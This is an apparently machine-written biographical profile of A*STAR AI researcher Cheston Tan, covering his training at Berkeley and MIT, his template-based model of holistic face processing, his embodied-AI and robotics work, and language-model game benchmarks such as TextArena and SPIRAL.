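# Cheston Tan: education, career and research at Singapore's A*STAR

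## Who is Cheston Tan, and what posts has he held?

Cheston Tan (full name Cheston Tan Yin Chet) is a Singaporean artificial intelligence (AI) researcher. He trained in engineering at the University of California, Berkeley, and in neuroscience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), then made his career at the Agency for Science, Technology and Research (A*STAR), Singapore's lead public research agency. His early research produced a computer model of how people recognise faces. He later turned to embodied AI, which learns and acts through a real or simulated body, and to games that test language models. He also contributed to a national expert report on AI research priorities in 2023 and an international one in 2025. In 2026 A*STAR listed him as head of Embodied AI and Robotics at its new institute for AI and computing.

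### A*STAR and its AI institutes

A*STAR runs laboratories in fields from biomedical science to engineering and also pays for the training of young scientists. Tan held one of its scholarships before becoming an employee.

Tan has spent most of his A*STAR career at two institutes that no longer exist separately, the Institute for Infocomm Research (I2R) and the Institute of High Performance Computing (IHPC). "Infocomm" is the usual Singaporean short form for information and communications technology. IHPC specialised in work that needs very powerful computers, such as large simulations. Both institutes did AI research. Tan has also belonged to the Centre for Frontier AI Research (CFAR), which A*STAR set up for fundamental work on AI. In a November 2025 list, A*STAR (2025) placed I2R and IHPC among its institutes and listed CFAR separately under "National Centres". A*STAR divides CFAR's research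 into five areas: theory and optimisation, AI for science, artificial general intelligence, sustainable AI, and resilient and safe AI.

A*STAR announced on 9 December 2025 that it would merge I2R and IHPC. Its chairman, Tan Chorh Chuan (2025), told a scientific conference in *Strengthening Singapore's Scientific Foundations for the Next Decade* that the agency was combining them to bring data, AI and computing "under one roof". He tied the plan to the government's next five-year research budget of 37 billion Singapore dollars, which makes those fields a priority. He also wanted the new institute to train "bilingual researchers" who are fluent in both AI and the science or industry where they apply it.

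The result is the A*STAR Institute of Advanced Intelligence and Computing (IAIC). A*STAR set 1 July 2026 as its first day of operation and announced that all earlier I2R and IHPC projects would continue under the new name. Work that a 2025 document places at I2R may therefore appear under IAIC a year later, although the people and the project are the same. IAIC's executive director, Su Yi, describes its mission as research at the intersection of data, AI and computing, emphasising "speed, scale and real-world deployment".

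CFAR kept its name through the merger. A*STAR now lists it as one of IAIC's centres, with Ivor Tsang as research director. The centre's *News* page on A*STAR's site still had new announcements in November 2026.

### Education and scholarships

Tan's first degree was a Bachelor of Science in electrical engineering and computer science, which he received from Berkeley in 2003. The year is from the title page of his doctoral thesis, *Towards a unified account of face (and maybe object) processing* (Tan, 2012). He graduated with highest honours, according to A*STAR's biography, *Dr Cheston Tan*.

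He then earned his doctorate from MIT's Department of Brain and Cognitive Sciences in June 2012. Tomaso Poggio, a professor there who builds computational models of vision, supervised his thesis, which proposes an explanation of how the brain processes faces. The thesis's title page, the better authority on the degree's formal name, lists it as "Doctor of Philosophy in Neuroscience". BrightSparks, a Singaporean scholarship guide that interviewed Tan in 2019, lists the field as "Computational Neuroscience", which is a fair description of his work.

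Singapore's public sector paid for both degrees. For Berkeley, Tan held an Overseas Merit Scholarship from the Public Service Commission (PSC). Hwa Chong Institution, a Singapore school whose students often win the award, calls it the country's "premier government scholarship" in its notice *Public Service Commission (PSC) Scholarship 2025*. According to Singapore Polytechnic's *74 awarded PSC scholarships* (2026), that year's recipients must work in the public service after their studies, and more than 60 of the 74 will take their degrees abroad. Tan received his award more than two decades earlier, and its conditions may have differed.

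Tan studied at MIT on A*STAR's National Science Scholarship. Abdullah (2026) reports in *25 years, 2,000 scholars* that this was the agency's first PhD scholarship. A*STAR launched it in 2001 to build a supply of scientists for Singapore, so Tan was among its earlier scholars. By the end of March 2026, the agency had granted 2,017 scholarships of all kinds to 1,954 people. Its scholars take on a bond, a commitment to work for a set period in return for the funding. A*STAR told Abdullah that the "vast majority" had met their obligations or were on course to do so, but gave no number for those who had not.

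In his BrightSparks interview, Tan described the scheme as a way to take a PhD at a leading overseas university and then have a broad choice of careers at A*STAR. He said that graduates often "move into adjacent fields", as he did when he went from the neuroscience of vision into AI.

A*STAR's biography lists nothing between the two degrees. Neurotree's *Cheston Tan, Ph.D*, an entry in a database of academic family trees that anyone with an account can edit, dates his time at MIT from 2006 to 2012. If that is right, he began his doctorate three years after graduating from Berkeley. He may have spent those years in the public service, which would fit the usual terms of a PSC scholarship, but that is a guess.

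### Posts at A*STAR

Tan's start date at A*STAR is also uncertain, but the evidence places it within about two years of his doctorate. A*STAR's biography names him as a co-leader of an agency-funded project that began in 2014. *Tan, Cheston*, a page in ML Anthology's index of machine-learning papers, lists two workshop papers he published that year with Joo-Hwee Lim, who was an I2R researcher.

The first explicit statement of where Tan worked dates from October 2015, when he gave I2R as his address on *Benchmarking neuromorphic vision* (Tan, Lallee and Orchard, 2015), a review of how to test cameras that imitate the eye's retina. In March 2016 he published *Neural Tuning Size in a Model of Primate Visual Processing* (Tan and Poggio, 2016) with his former supervisor. That paper lists him at both MIT and I2R's Visual Computing Department. The MIT address probably reflects the origin of the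 work, which continues the subject of his thesis, so it is weak evidence for a second job.

By February 2019, Tan was managing as well as doing research. BrightSparks introduced him as programme manager of the A*STAR AI Initiative, in charge of recruiting AI researchers and developing new AI programmes. He said A*STAR had long been strong in separate branches of AI, and that the initiative was meant to coordinate them and connect them to uses such as drug discovery and materials science. He said he was most excited by the chance to develop the strategy "from the ground-up".

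At the same time, he was principal investigator, or scientific leader, of the Human-Centric AI programme, whose team worked on machines that interact more naturally with people. He explained the choice of subject by saying that Singapore expected its workforce to stagnate or shrink while its population aged quickly, and would need machines that could work alongside people and help look after them.

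*A Survey of Embodied AI* (Duan, Yu and colleagues, 2021) lists Tan in its author biographies as a senior scientist at I2R. The survey first came out in March 2021, but the version with that biography cites work from later that year, so he held the title in late 2021 or soon after. *A Foundational Research Capabilities Report on New Foundations of AI* (2023), a study for the National Research Foundation, which funds much of Singapore's research, lists him among its team with the same research grade but a different affiliation, "Senior Scientist, Centre for Frontier AI Research".

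In April 2025, the Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI) described him with a higher-sounding title, principal researcher at A*STAR, without naming an institute or centre (*Cheston TAN*, 2025).

His most recent documented post is at IAIC, an A*STAR institute whose management page, in a copy from August 2026, lists him as "Chapter Head, Embodied AI & Robotics". A chapter is a field of expertise, and IAIC has five others: applied AI systems and agents, data and knowledge, high performance computing, models and intelligence, and safety and security. The institute also has research directors for sectors of the economy, such as healthcare and semiconductors, so Tan's role is to develop a technical capability, while colleagues apply such capabilities to particular industries.

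Some of A*STAR's web pages seem to conflict with this sequence. The *Our Team* page for CFAR lists Tan as an investigator, but his photograph is labelled "Cheston Tan, IHPC". *EMBODIED ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE (EMBODIED AI)* lists him as jointly affiliated with I2R and CFAR. The most likely explanation is that CFAR's investigators also belong to one of the larger institutes, since several of Tan's colleagues on the team page also have an I2R or IHPC label. If so, he could be at CFAR and an institute at the same time, and his home institute changed at some point. Because the pages are undated, they don't show when he was with IHPC, or whether he moved there from I2R or the other way around.

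Some descriptions of Tan's work at CFAR give his title as "senior principal scientist". That title does not appear in A*STAR's biography of him, on the IAIC management page, in the 2023 report or on the 2025 conference page. It may be a real promotion that those sources omit, since the biography gives no job title and the management page gives only his function, but it could just as easily be a garbled form of "principal researcher". Until an institutional source confirms it, the grades safe to report are "senior scientist" (2021 and 2023) and "principal researcher" (2025), with "chapter head" as his management role in 2026.

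Neurotree also names three people who worked under him at A*STAR: Jiafei Duan, a research assistant from 2019 to 2021 and lead author of the embodied AI survey; M Ganesh Kumar, a research scientist in 2022 and 2023; and Ishaan Singh Rawal, who joined in 2022. Users compile these lists by hand, so there may well have been others.

### Honours and service to the field

A*STAR's biography of Tan lists five awards. The earliest is the Chancellor Tien Award for Engineering and Computer Science, from Berkeley. At MIT he received a graduate fellowship named after Mark Gorenberg. He also won the university's Walle Nauta Award for graduate teaching, the only one of the five that recognises something other than study or research.

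The remaining two awards are the A*STAR Talent Award and a travel award from the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the main annual meetings in machine learning. Such travel awards help researchers, often students, with the cost of attending. A*STAR does not explain what the Talent Award was for, and the biography does not date any of the five awards. SCAI's page repeats the passage word for word, so it is not independent confirmation.

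The biography also describes Tan as an associate editor of *IEEE Transactions on Cognitive and Developmental Systems*, a journal on machines that learn and develop in ways inspired by living things. An associate editor typically finds reviewers for a submitted paper and recommends whether the journal should accept it.

He has done comparable work for three large AI conferences. He was an area chair for the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), overseeing the reviews for a batch of submissions and recommending a decision on each. He also sat on the senior programme committees of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) conference and the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), whose members guide the discussion among reviewers and summarise it for the chairs. These roles usually last for a single year's conference,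 and the biography does not give the years. It describes the editorship in the present tense, but the identical text was already online in April 2025, so it is firm evidence only that he held the post then.

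## How did his MIT research explain face recognition?

In his 2012 doctoral thesis, Tan asked whether people process faces differently from other objects and, if so, how. Psychologists already knew that turning a picture upside down impairs recognition of faces much more than recognition of most other things. They also knew that people tend to perceive a face as a whole, so that one part changes how another looks. They called this holistic processing, but they disagreed about what it is and had little idea how nerve cells could produce it. Tan proposed that the brain compares faces with unusually large stored patterns, or templates, and that it uses the same basic method for faces and objects.

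Poggio supervised Tan's thesis, and James DiCarlo, Pawan Sinha and David Sheinberg served on the committee. Tan also credited Nancy Kanwisher, a neuroscientist known for her research on the brain's face area, with shaping the thesis as much as anyone. For the thesis, he ran pictures of faces through a computer model and compared the output with published experiments on people.

### The composite face effect

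Tan built the thesis around the composite face effect, which Young, Hellawell and Hay discovered in 1987. Suppose a researcher cuts a photograph of a man's face in half across the nose, then joins one copy of the top half to the lower half of a second man's face and another copy to the lower half of a third man's. Viewers sometimes judge the identical top halves to be different, even though she has told them to ignore the lower halves. They make fewer mistakes if she slides the lower halves sideways so that the faces no longer line up.

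The usual explanation is that viewers automatically fuse two aligned halves into one face, and that misalignment "disrupts" the fusion. Tan objected that this explanation describes the result without giving a mechanism.

### How the model works

He looked for one in HMAX, a model of object recognition that Maximilian Riesenhuber and Poggio published in 1999. It imitates the series of brain areas through which primates recognise what they see. Tan used existing software for it and changed only the templates. The model processes a picture in five steps:

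1. It makes copies of the picture at ten different sizes.
2. At each point of each copy, filters measure the strength of edges in four orientations, much as cells do in the first visual area of the brain.
3. It keeps only the strongest edge response in each small neighbourhood, so that a slight shift of the picture makes little difference. This leaves edge maps at nine scales, from fine to coarse.
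4. It compares the maps with 1,000 templates. Each template is a stored piece of the edge map of a training face, and Tan took 20 pieces at random from each of 50 faces.
5. For each template, it keeps the best match found at any position and scale.

The picture has now become a list of 1,000 numbers between 0 and 1, one for each template. To imitate a person comparing two pictures, Tan calculated the distance between their lists, *a* and *b*:

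*d* = √[(*a*₁ − *b*₁)² + (*a*₂ − *b*₂)² + … + (*a*₁₀₀₀ − *b*₁₀₀₀)²]

He counted the answer as "same" if *d* was below a set threshold and as "different" otherwise. He also dimmed the lower half of each face to a tenth of its brightness to represent a viewer's effort to ignore it.

### Why the size of the templates matters

Tan hypothesized that face processing is distinctive because it uses large, coarse templates, while object processing uses small, fine ones. He tested all four combinations of size and coarseness. The shares of the face in this table are calculated from his approximate face sizes on each map.

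| Templates | Size in map units | Share of the face | Composite effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, coarse | 12 × 12 | 39% | Yes |
| Large, fine | 24 × 24 | 57% | Yes |
| Small, coarse | 4 × 4 | 4% | No |
| Small, fine | 12 × 12 | 14% | No |

The effect of misalignment therefore depends on how much of the face a template covers. A large template often spans both halves of a composite, covering, for example, an eye and part of the mouth. When the lower half slides sideways, nothing in the picture matches that template well any more, so its response falls. Because this happens for both pictures, the distance between their responses generally shrinks, and more pairs drop below the threshold for "same". Accuracy rises because the top halves really are the same. A small template that covers only an eye matches it equally well wherever the jaw is, so misalignment changes almost nothing.

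On this account, misalignment makes the model more likely to answer "same", rather than helping it see the top half more clearly. This fits a criticism that Isabel Gauthier's research group made of the standard experiment. The group found that misalignment shifts people towards answering "same" and suggested that this bias might explain the whole effect. Tan replied that holistic processing could cause both the bias and the effect.

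Coarseness is not necessary for the effect, but Tan kept it in his theory for other reasons, which he presented as speculation. Babies see poorly, so the first face templates they acquire would be blurred. A blurred template would still be useful for faces because they all share one basic layout, unlike lamps or chairs. Coarse templates might also explain why people so readily see faces in clouds and other objects.

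### Upside-down faces and photographic negatives

Experiments on upside-down composites had given conflicting results. Of the eight standard-design studies that Tan reviewed, six found no composite effect and two found a reduced one. In his simulation, turning aligned composites upside down cut the average response of the large templates from 0.79 to 0.46. Misalignment could then reduce the response only a little further, so the composite effect was small. Tan argued that an effect of that size could easily disappear in a noisy experiment, so the studies might not contradict each other. He concluded that inversion does not switch off a special face process, because the model processes upside-down faces in the same way as upright ones but finds poorer matches.

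People find it hard to recognise faces in photographic negatives, yet three studies had found that negatives still produce the composite effect. The model reproduced both results. Reversing the contrast lowered the average response only from 0.79 to 0.73, because edges remain when light and dark are swapped, so misalignment had much the same effect as before. But individual templates responded differently to the negative. On average, the model's responses to the positive and negative versions of one face differed more than its responses to two different faces in the same contrast, which would make it hard to match a negative to its original.

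The model did less well on objects. In experiments, contrast reversal barely impairs recognition of chairs and several other kinds of object, but in the model it impaired both the small, fine templates and the large ones. Tan suggested that the objects in those experiments differed mainly in shape, whereas faces also differ in colouring. He cited one study in which adding colouring cues to artificial objects made contrast reversal more harmful to recognition. His explanation is reasonable, but he offered it after the model's prediction had failed.

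### The later papers: three effects from one setting

Tan and Poggio developed the idea in two papers that use the term "neural tuning size" for the share of a face that a template covers. Tan and Poggio (2014), in *Neural tuning size is a key factor underlying holistic face processing*, a preprint, applied it to three standard signs of holistic processing:

- For the composite effect, they used 20 faces and set the threshold so that accuracy on aligned pairs was close to 75%.
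- For the inversion effect, they measured the distances between all 1,225 possible pairs of 50 faces, upright and upside down.
- For the whole-part effect, they simulated a memory test. People who have studied a face are better at picking out its eyes when they see them within a whole face than when they see the eyes alone.

Tan and Poggio published the final version in *PLoS ONE* in 2016. Large templates produced a clear composite effect (p = 0.001), and small ones produced none (p = 0.85). The inversion effect grew steadily from small to medium to large templates, and the whole-part effect was also larger with large templates (p = 0.001). According to the paper, no single model had accounted for all three effects before.

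A single large template was enough to produce the composite effect, although it covered less than half the face. The 1,000 small templates did not produce it, even though together they covered the face about 43 times over. So in this model, covering every part of a face is not enough for holistic processing, and no template has to contain the whole face. The preprint also reports a test of whether large templates produce stronger effects only because their total coverage is greater. Even 100 large templates produced a bigger inversion effect than 1,000 small ones.

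In his thesis, Tan had mostly avoided statistics such as these p-values, calling them "rather meaningless" in a simulation without realistic noise. By that standard, the p-values show that the model behaves consistently but give little indication of how strong the effects would be in people.

The choice of pictures is a more serious limit. Tan used only pictures of faces, even to simulate object processing, so that any difference had to come from the templates. "Object-like" processing here therefore means processing a face with small templates, and the simulations do not test how the model handles real cars or houses. The faces were also all male, seen from the front and taken from one database. Tan and Poggio acknowledged that the model leaves out gaze and expression, and that template size may not be the only difference between face and object processing.

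### Rival explanations

Other researchers had already proposed explanations. Garrison Cottrell and colleagues reproduced the composite effect in 2002 with a model that compresses edge information from the whole face. Tan objected that they had not identified which part of their model caused the effect, or shown that the effect weakens for upside-down faces and objects. A 2006 model by Jiang and colleagues attributed the inversion effect to how selective face cells are, without reference to template size. Doris Tsao and Margaret Livingstone proposed that the brain first detects a whole, upright face in normal contrast and only then applies special processing. Tan pointed out that negatives and rotated faces should fail such a test, yet people still show the composite effect for them.

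He compared his account most closely with the usual one, in which the lower half of a face influences how the upper half looks unless the two are misaligned. The accounts differ on pairs of faces whose upper halves are different. If misalignment weakens all responses, as Tan proposed, people should wrongly answer "same" more often on those pairs. The usual account makes no clear prediction when the lower halves also differ. Tan found six published experiments that reported the relevant figures. Accuracy fell in five, as he predicted, but only one fall, from 87% to 81%, was known to be statistically significant.

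He then tried a different measure of distance, which ignores the overall strength of the responses. The model still showed the composite effect, but it now behaved as the usual account predicts on pairs with different top halves and identical lower halves. The simulations therefore support large templates more firmly than they support Tan's explanation of how template responses lead to a decision.

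### Evidence from other researchers

Recordings from monkeys fit the theory well. Freiwald, Tsao and Livingstone found in *A face feature space in the macaque temporal lobe* (2009) that cells in one face area respond to particular groups of face parts. Tan and Poggio noted that these cells were tuned to at most four of the seven parts tested, which is what templates larger than an eye but smaller than a face would produce. However, the recordings came before the thesis, so Tan's model did not predict them in advance. *A mixture of sparse coding models explaining properties of face neurons* (2017) describes a different model that also reproduces several properties of these cells, so the recordings do not favor Tan's model alone.

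The closest later support is *Holistic face recognition is an emergent phenomenon of spatial processing* (2021), which attributes holistic processing to the large receptive fields of face-selective brain regions. A receptive field is the area of a scene to which a cell or group of cells responds. Both explanations depend on combining information over a large part of the face, but the mechanisms differ. In Tan's model, every final unit, large or small, can respond to its pattern anywhere in the picture, so receptive fields cannot explain the difference between large and small units. The 2021 paper also attributes the trouble with upside-down faces to a change in the area those brain regions cover, while Tan attributes it to poorer matches.

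Some behavioural results are harder to reconcile with Tan's theory. He expected holistic effects to weaken gradually as a picture becomes less like a face. *The composite effect reveals that human (but not other primate) faces* (2023) examined this kind of question with a range of natural images and concluded, as its full title states, that only human faces are special to humans. Monkey faces have much the same layout as human ones, so Tan's theory would suggest that they produce at least a small composite effect, though an experiment could miss it.

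Tan also argued that holistic processing and sensitivity to the spacing of features are the same thing, because moving the eyes apart spoils the match with a large template. *Second-order facial features are processed analytically in composite faces* (2025) states the opposite conclusion in its title, that spacing ("second-order" features) is processed part by part ("analytically"). It also describes two competing definitions of holistic processing, one based on whole-face templates and the other on a habit of attention learned from long experience with faces. Tan's model gives a mechanism for a version of the template view, but it does not rule out a learned habit in people, because the only form of attention in the model is dimming pixels.

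*The composite face effect is robust against perceptual misfit* (2021) reports that the effect is just as strong when the two halves of the face clash in skin tone, texture and local shape. This counts against the idea that the halves must look like one natural face before people combine them. The result fits Tan's theory if coarse templates tolerate such clashes, but his simulations did not test whether they do.

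In their 2016 paper, Tan and Poggio proposed a more direct experiment. People would look freely around a face through a window that followed their gaze, seeing all of it but only part at a time. If template size is the cause, holistic processing should disappear with a small window and return with a larger one that still shows less than the whole face.

### Further work with Poggio

Tan and his former supervisor, Poggio, took up a wider aim of the thesis in *Faces as a "Model Category" for Visual Object Recognition* (2013). Biologists study fruit flies and mice partly because what they learn carries over to other species. Tan and Poggio argued that vision scientists could use faces in the same way, since people recognise them well and scientists have several good methods for studying how the brain does it. The argument works only if the brain handles faces and objects in similar ways, and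 they offered the template results as evidence that it does.

They became more cautious about where large templates come from. In a 2013 report, they suggested that babies might acquire them by seeing so many faces close up. In the 2014 preprint that replaced it, they proposed a mixture of inborn factors and early experience, and in the 2016 paper they took no position.

Tan and Poggio also worked together on the theory of machine learning. In *Deep Convolutional Networks are Hierarchical Kernel Machines* (2015), they, Fabio Anselmi and Lorenzo Rosasco showed that the layered networks that had become standard for image recognition, which alternate filtering and pooling much as HMAX does, can be mathematically equivalent to stacks of kernel machines. Kernel machines are an older kind of program that measures how similar an input is to stored examples.

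A grant from A*STAR's Visiting Investigatorship Programme paid for some of the research with Poggio, according to the 2014 preprint. REVIVE, the project Tan began co-leading in 2014, ran until 2018.

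## What has he worked on at A*STAR?

Before REVIVE ended, Tan had already begun projects on machines that understand what people are doing and help them do it. His biography from A*STAR lists four other grants:

| Project | Years | Tan's role |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid, Anticipatory Action and Event Recognition | 2017–2021 | Principal investigator |
| Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence | 2017–2020 | Principal investigator |
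| Human-Robot Collaborative AI for Advanced Manufacturing and Engineering | 2018–2023 | Lead principal investigator |
| Composing and Constructing Conceptual Knowledge to Reason about Relationships | 2022–2025 | Principal investigator |

The National Research Foundation and the Israel Science Foundation jointly funded the work on action recognition. "Anticipatory" recognition means identifying an action before it is finished, so that a robot could start to respond while a person is still reaching for a tool. Tan and Basura Fernando, a computer vision researcher at A*STAR, also published a 2020 paper with Hakan Bilen, *Weakly Supervised Gaussian Networks for Action Detection*, about finding when an action happens in a video. "Weakly supervised" means that the training labels list the actions in a video but not when they occur. In *Learning why do we do what we do*, Fernando also lists a preprint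 with Tan, *Abductive Action Inference*. Abduction is reasoning from evidence to its most likely explanation, in this case from a scene to the actions that produced it.

The human-centric programme is the one on natural interaction that Tan described in his 2019 interview. The newest grant was for a more abstract project which, judging by its title, aimed to enable AI systems to build new concepts from old ones and reason about how things are related. Similarly, people who know the words "red", "cup" and "behind" can understand "the red cup behind the kettle" the first time they hear it.

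### Robots that work alongside people

The manufacturing grant belongs to a programme called Collab AI. According to A*STAR's *IHPC Tech Hub*, it is meant for complex jobs that factories cannot easily automate, but where a robot could take over the dangerous, awkward or repetitive parts. It mainly targets factories that make small batches of many different products, because reprogramming a robot for each product costs too much.

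The programme therefore developed ways to teach a robot without writing code. With one method, TAILOR, the robot examines a new object and trains its own detector, so people don't have to collect and label pictures. I2R developed another, CHRIS, which learns the steps of a task from a human demonstration. CHRIS was one of five finalists for the 2021 innovation award of Kuka, a robot manufacturer. Other teams worked on spoken questions and answers, and on transferring skills from simulation to real robots. A*STAR reports trials in testing consumer products and harvesting edible plants, but gives no results.

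Tan's contribution to this is hard to determine. His biography lists him as lead principal investigator, while the IHPC page lists IHPC as the programme's leader, in collaboration with I2R, another A*STAR centre and three universities. He may have led the programme across several institutes, but neither page attributes a particular invention to him.

### The 2021 survey of embodied AI

The manufacturing and Singapore–Israel grants also paid for *A Survey of Embodied AI*, which Tan wrote with Jiafei Duan, Samson Yu, Hui Li Tan and Hongyuan Zhu. It contrasts embodied AI with "internet AI", which learns from collections of pictures and text. Training a real robot is slow and expensive, so most researchers used simulated rooms.

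The survey compares nine simulators, released between 2016 and 2020, on seven features:

- **Environment:** whether designers built the rooms from digital models or scanned real ones.
- **Physics:** whether the simulator handles only collisions and gravity, or also cloth, liquids and soft objects.
- **Object type:** whether the objects come from research datasets or from online stores of 3D models.
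- **Object property:** whether objects can change state, as an apple does when someone slices it.
- **Controller:** whether users control the agent through code, a virtual robot or virtual reality.
- **Action:** whether the agent can only move around or can also handle things.
- **Multi-agent:** whether several agents can act together.

Only two simulators, Habitat-Sim and iGibson, used scans of real places, and only ThreeDWorld had the advanced physics. The survey identifies the lack of a simulator with both as an obstacle to moving trained agents into the real world. Its explanation for the popularity of AI2-THOR, iGibson and Habitat-Sim, a combination of realism, scalability and interactivity, is less convincing, because its own comparison lists Habitat-Sim as having no physics and no action except navigation. Speed may better explain Habitat-Sim's popularity, since it could draw 10,000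 frames a second and most of the others could draw a few hundred at best.

The survey then arranges the main research tasks as a pyramid, with each task depending on the skills below it. In exploration, at the bottom, an agent builds up a picture of an unfamiliar place. In navigation, the next level, it travels to a given point or object. In embodied question answering, at the top, it has to move around to find the answer to a question, such as whether there is an egg in the fridge. By 2021, one agent with a GPS and compass, trained for 2.5 billion steps, could reach a given point by a route within 3–5% of the shortest. Finding a named object was harder, because the agent also had to recognise it and guess where it might be.

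The field has since moved towards large general models. A*STAR's job notice *Scientist, Autonomous Systems & Robotics, IAIC* (2026) lists experience with vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and instructions and produce robot movements. A*STAR's *AI for Manufacturing* describes researchers replicating such models to learn what they can do in robotics. The survey left out physical robots, but one interviewee told FutureCIO (2026) that human-shaped robots were moving from trials to targeted use in factories and warehouses. The survey is now mainly useful as a record of the field just before this change.

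### An agent that asks for help

Tan worked on navigation aids for people before he turned to robots. Neurotree lists a 2016 paper on a wearable indoor guide among his publications. *Good Time to Ask* (2022), by Jenny Zhang, Yu, Duan and Tan, describes a simulated robot that asks a person for directions.

The robot had to find an object, such as an apple or a bowl, in a kitchen in AI2-THOR. It could turn, move forward 25 centimetres, look up or down, or stop. It succeeded if it stopped within a metre of the object with the object in view, and it had at most 500 steps. Some versions could also "ask", and a simulated teacher then marked the pixels that showed the object, or returned a blank picture if the object was out of view.

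The robot learned by trial and error. It received 10 points for success and lost 0.01 for every step, so finding the object in 100 steps earned 9 points and wandering for all 500 cost 5. Asking cost the same as any other step. Zhang and colleagues trained each version for 10 million steps in ten kitchens with five kinds of object, and then tested it in five new kitchens and with two new objects, a cup and bread. They also varied how often the teacher was present during training. These are the success rates, in per cent:

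| Teacher in training | Teacher in test | Familiar kitchen and object | New kitchen | New object | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | No | 35.2 | 18.6 | 13.0 | 11.9 |
| Always | Yes | 70.9 | 71.4 | 37.0 | 26.3 |
| Always | No | 4.8 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| 75% of episodes | Yes | 72.1 | 50.1 | 24.8 | 8.6 |
| 75% of episodes | No | 33.9 | 18.1 | 18.5 | 6.7 |
| 25% of episodes | Yes | 51.6 | 35.7 | 15.1 | 6.6 |
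| 25% of episodes | No | 40.6 | 23.1 | 13.3 | 7.9 |

Help raised the success rate by an average of 32 percentage points when the teacher was always there. But a robot that had always had a teacher was almost helpless without one, and did far worse than a robot that had never had help. Removing the teacher from some training episodes largely solved this problem. When both the kitchen and the object were new, though, the robots trained with a part-time teacher did worse than the one that had never had a teacher, even when they could ask for help.

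When the teacher replied only yes or no, success in familiar settings was 32.8%, slightly below the rate with no help. A sentence giving the object's colour, distance and position in the picture worked about as well as marked pixels, and better for new objects.

It is less clear whether the robot learned *when* to ask. Zhang and colleagues gave each possible position of the object a likelihood of 1 and lowered it as the robot gathered evidence. They measured the robot's uncertainty as the sum of the likelihoods minus the largest one. With 50 possible positions, it starts at 49, and it reaches zero when only one position is left. In most tests, a question reduced this figure more than a movement did. But the measure favours questions, because it treats an answer as ruling out every visible position, while looking affects only positions within two metres.

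Even so, in familiar settings the robot with a permanent teacher asked 58% of its questions when its estimated uncertainty was already below a tenth of its starting value. Zhang and colleagues partly attribute this to the uncertainty measure, which is calculated as if the robot never forgets what it has seen. The reward may also have contributed, since it gave the robot no incentive to save the teacher's time. The robot did learn not to ask twice in a row, which would have brought no new information.

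The teacher in these experiments was also never wrong. When the researchers distorted its answers during testing, the success rate fell by an average of 12 points. They acknowledged that perfect feedback is unrealistic, and they did not try the method on a physical robot or with human teachers.

### TextArena

Tan's later work with language models also puts an AI system among other players, but in text-based games instead of a kitchen. *TextArena* (Guertler, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presented a collection of games in which language models play each other or people. Leon Guertler and Bobby Cheng were colleagues of Tan's at A*STAR, and the paper lists Tan at both CFAR and IHPC. The collection had 74 games at publication, from chess to Diplomacy, although about a quarter were not fully implemented.

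The best models were approaching full marks on many fixed tests, and writing harder ones was becoming difficult. A contest needs no human judge and has no maximum score, so its results can rank players as long as one is better than another. Guertler and colleagues particularly wanted to test social abilities such as negotiation, deception and theory of mind, which is the ability to work out what others believe or want.

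#### How one game works

Kuhn Poker is a good example because it is so small. The pack has only a jack, a queen and a king. Each of the two players puts in one chip and receives one card. A player may then bet one more chip, and the other must either call by matching the bet or fold and lose the first chip. If the other player calls, the higher card wins.

Suppose you hold the jack and your opponent bets. You cannot win, so calling loses two chips and folding loses one, and you should fold. The queen is more difficult. If *p* is the chance that your opponent has the jack and is bluffing, then on average calling gives you

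2*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 2 chips.

Folding gives you −1, so calling is better if *p*, the chance that the bet is a bluff, is more than a quarter. An opponent who always bets with the king makes *p* exactly a quarter by also betting with the jack one time in three. The game might test theory of mind because a player who can tell that an opponent bluffs more often than that can profit from it.

#### From results to skills

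TextArena converts wins and losses into ratings with TrueSkill, a system for matching players in online games. Each model starts with an estimated skill of 25 and an uncertainty of 8.3. With TrueSkill's usual settings, if two newcomers play, the winner's estimate rises to about 29, the loser's falls to about 21, and the uncertainty for both drops to about 7.2. Later results change the estimates less as the uncertainty shrinks. All human players share one rating under the name "Humanity".

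Guertler and colleagues labelled each game with up to five of ten skills and gave each label a weight. A model's score for a skill is the weighted average of its ratings in the games labelled with that skill. Kuhn Poker counts towards strategic planning, theory of mind, bluffing and uncertainty estimation. Negotiation is not one of the ten skills, and the closest to it is persuasion.

These scores measure how well a model plays games that the researchers associate with a skill, which is weaker evidence than a direct test of that skill. A player can avoid losing money at Kuhn Poker in the long run, averaged over both seats, by bluffing and calling at fixed rates without thinking about the opponent. Guertler and colleagues also caution that results depend on understanding the rules and the required format as well as on playing well. Some reasoning models, for example, revealed their own cards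 or secret roles during play.

### Training on games and playing in other languages

TextArena was also meant for training, and Tan co-authored the best-known attempt to use it that way. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained small language models by having each one play noughts and crosses, Kuhn Poker and a simple negotiation game against itself. The opponent improves along with the model, and nobody has to write questions or mark answers.

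One side of a game sometimes has an advantage, so Liu and colleagues kept a running average of the result for each side of each game and subtracted it from the score. If the first player in noughts and crosses averages +0.3, a win for that player counts as 0.7 and a loss as −1.3. Without this correction, the models gradually stopped writing out their reasoning, and their answers shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none.

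Surprisingly, practice at games improved performance on tests of mathematics and general reasoning. The average score of one model, Qwen3-4B-Base, rose from 34.0% to 44.5% across eight tests. Training the same model to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model raised the score only to 39.7%, while practice at Kuhn Poker alone raised it to 43.4%. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model learned general habits, such as working through a problem case by case. Late in training, this habit appeared in 72% of its game records and 71% of its mathematics solutions.

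Some of Qwen3-4B-Base's improvement may instead have come from learning to give answers in a usable form. The model had not been trained to follow instructions, and before SPIRAL it won only 17.5% of its noughts and crosses games against a Google model, while a player choosing moves at random won 24.5%. This suggests that it often failed to make legal moves. Models with more previous training gained much less, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improving by 2.0 points and a model already trained on reasoning problems by 1.4.

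*Skill Issue* (Cheng, Gaber and colleagues, August 2026), which Tan co-authored, examined the effect of presentation by having two copies of the same model play each other while reading the rules in different languages. Everything else stayed the same, so any consistent difference in results had to come from the language. The team translated 65 games into more than 190 languages, and native speakers checked the versions used in the experiment, which covered six games and eight languages. Three small models played 518,400 matches in all.

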